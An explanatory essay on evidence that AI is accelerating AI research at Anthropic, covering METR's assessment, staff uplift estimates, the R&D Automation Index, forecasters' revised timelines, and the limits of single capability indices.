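METR has worried for some time about uplift estimates from staff. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 gave uplift estimates with a median of 2 and a mean above 3. METR's Hjalmar Wijk, quoted by the LessWrong writer wunan, suspected that the figures were inflated but thought Anthropic had provided very little evidence to rule out a dramatic acceleration.

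METR (2026) made a more detailed criticism in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had also shown that such answers can be badly calibrated. METR also criticized the report's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

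Another approach starts from output. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed each line of code was as useful and concise as before, which is doubtful because Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased lines of code far more than releases of finished software. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

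For its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic divided the making of its models into 378 kinds of task, such as designing experiments and repairing failed training runs. Each month Claude rates how much of each task AI does, from 0 (none) to 5 (all of it). AI "leads" a task if it takes a general request and does most of the work, with a person approving the result. According to Globaia, the share of work that AI led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI did no part of the work entirely by itself.

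Claude's ratings matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time, but an error of one level can change whether AI is rated as "leading" a task or collaborating on it. The human ratings are also a noisy standard, since two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time.

Even with perfect ratings, the index would be hard to extrapolate. If the share of work that AI leads keeps growing by five percentage points a month, its average from March to August, it will reach 90% in about September 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as shares that start near zero usually do, it will reach 90% in January 2027. The last tasks that AI comes to lead may also matter most. In Epoch AI's map of 62 research tasks, AI gives people only minor help with choosing research topics, allocating compute and deciding what to release. These decisions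 could hold back research even after AI leads nearly everything else.

OpenAI's records give a less favourable picture, and Naam used them to argue that METR's chart overstates what AI can do in real research. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* agrees that horizons are shorter on laboratories' internal tasks than on METR's, but puts the difference at a factor of two or three and reports no sign that it is growing rapidly. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't published records as detailed as OpenAI's, so his analysis can't settle whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

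### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addressed that question with data from inside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The company's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year after that, 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 is due to AI, AI alone makes progress about 1.7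 times as fast.

Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. The 1.4 figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, but too low if competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Zvi notes that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in speed, could explain the results from public models alone. The case for a lasting change therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders can't test.

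"Twice as fast" also depends on the index's units, which have no fixed meaning. Most of the tests have clear answers, so progress on open-ended work may have sped up less.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them 12 times as productive. These estimates came from informal polls and interviews, but even if accurate, they are compatible with METR's much lower figure. If AI makes 45% of the research process 12 times as fast and the rest (such as waiting for training runs) takes as long as before, the whole process becomes 1.7 times as fast. A forecaster who entered 12 as the coding uplift in the uplift formula would predict that the automated coder is four months away.

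Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. METR's judgement is still better evidence than a company's account of itself, but accepting the 80% figure means trusting a few researchers.

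### A lasting jump or a feedback loop

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They calculated that an AI-driven speed-up of this size was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. If nobody deliberately slows development, all six authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly all mental work before 2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

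The forecast dates depend on whether progress keeps accelerating. If the pace stays at double its old rate, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If better AI keeps making research faster, the project's model gives four to five years' worth. METR's data are compatible with both. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, where the old rate was 15 points a year, AI models would gain about 30 points during 2027 in the first case and 60 to 75 in the second. The difference should be visible by the middle of the year.

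In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks the feedback loop into three stages. Higher capability must provide more research labour, the extra labour must increase total research effort, and the extra effort must raise capability again. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the evidence for the first stage, because a moderate rise in the ECI seems to have brought a large increase in useful labour.

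The evidence for the second stage is weaker. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and extra labour helps little if they must wait for that computing power. Davidson thinks a doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims about this bottleneck, but a shortage of compute could still limit progress later. On the third stage, he sees a little evidence that research effort produces more progress than he had thought, because progress also sped up for reasons other than AI's help.

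AI can speed up AI research without causing runaway growth. Suppose each ten-point gain in capability doubles the speed of research, and the first gain takes eight months. If every gain needs the same amount of work, the second takes four months and the third takes two. If each gain needs twice as much work as the last, every gain takes eight months. Davidson therefore made a large update towards earlier automation of AI research, but only a moderate one towards an explosion in capability afterwards.

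The speed-up may also be smaller than METR's central estimate. Globaia reports that Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman suggest a single larger training run could have caused much of the apparent change. If the true speed-up is only 1.2 to 1.5, they expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, around 2030 instead of 2027.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

The project's dates for an automated coder and anything more capable have not been tested yet, so its record consists of nearer-term predictions. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review, found that events were about one month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025, though it described the predictions it checked as the easiest to verify. In August 2026 the project estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

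That percentage depends on which predictions the graders count and how they combine them. AI's measured effect on the speed of AI software research was far behind the forecast, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up's starting value. Their largest error was in predicting how much attention the public would pay to AI. They considered excluding that prediction because public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, and excluding it would have raised the measured pace. The scenario can therefore score well overall and still overestimate how much AI speeds up AI research.

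The AI 2027 forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. In November 2025, Marcus argued in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Kokotajlo's move to later dates proved the forecast had lacked a sound basis. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as METR's estimate, although he was the most bullish of the forecasters. A year after Marcus's article, Kokotajlo's dates were again in 2027. Lifland's median date for the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's assessment.

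Large revisions can be a reasonable response to strong evidence, but they show that the earlier models did little to narrow down the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts the direction of the change but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Broader panels expect much later dates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, and the median for superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, is 2047. Under the institute's demanding definition, AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

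The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but it doesn't show by how much. A forecaster can underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be right that benchmarks provide little information about most occupations.

Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts will be hard to grade even after their dates pass. Since August 2026, it has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If laboratories slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive has called for them to do, a missed date would not count against the forecast.

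### Watching for milestones

Forecasters can also track changes inside AI companies, such as growth in the share of code changes that are mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. Cotra wants companies to disclose this share. Tracking it doesn't require converting an index score into a date for automation. If the share approached 100% and the software kept working, people would have largely stopped doing one part of the research process.

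Anthropic's safety policy contains a milestone for research speed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches it only if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating research rather than other inputs, such as faster growth in compute. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have stronger security and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time it reaches the milestone.

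People who examined the evidence still disagreed about whether Anthropic had reached the milestone. The company said in its August risk report that it had not. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. By early November, Anthropic said it might reach the threshold imminently, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, is consistent with either view.

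A milestone is therefore most useful when people can observe it directly. They cannot observe the automated coder this way, because no company will fire all its engineers to test whether it would rather keep the AI. It would be easier to recognise when a laboratory first stops needing a person to approve the results of some kind of research task, or when AI first trains a major model without human decisions. These events give less warning than a trend, because they happen only once the change is under way, but forecasters can use them to check a trend. If the Automation Index reaches 90% and people still approve every result, the index has overstated how close full automation is.

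### Whether one index could forecast transformative change

The best argument for a single index is that very different tests have shown the same changes in pace. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. A forecaster who followed only the ECI would have noticed the acceleration without choosing the right benchmark in advance.

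An index is also practical for modelling feedback between AI and research, because such a model needs one quantity that rises with research effort and in turn speeds up research. The AI Futures Project now uses the ECI to display progress in its model. An acceleration in Anthropic's version of the ECI was the central evidence in the assessment that moved several forecasters' dates by years.

METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure how fast research was progressing, so the index was both the proposed predictor and the outcome. Faster growth in the ECI is therefore weak evidence that it predicts anything outside the tests. To establish that it does, researchers would have to show that laboratories with higher-scoring models later finish more research, measured without benchmark scores.

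A single number also leaves out differences large enough to change a forecast. Redwood Research estimates that AI's 50% time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. A system with a 16-hour horizon on METR's tasks would then have a horizon of about eight working weeks on easily checked software tasks, but only five to eight hours on a typical internal task at an AI company. Redwood had expected the horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times longer than on METR's. It could not have corrected that mistake using an index score, because the same average is compatible with a gap of either size.

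OpenAI has proposed another single measure of the pace of progress. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that the company published how the "perplexity" of its models has improved during pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next. It has no answer key to leak and doesn't depend on which exams are popular, but predicting text resembles paid work even less than benchmark tasks do.

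Any of these measures may help forecast the next year of technical progress, because the level needed for a given result is close to levels that existing models have reached. The level needed for transformative change is much further away. A forecaster who knew the record ECI for every month until 2035 would still have to guess what score would let a laboratory work without human researchers, and how long the rest of the economy would take to use the laboratory's results.
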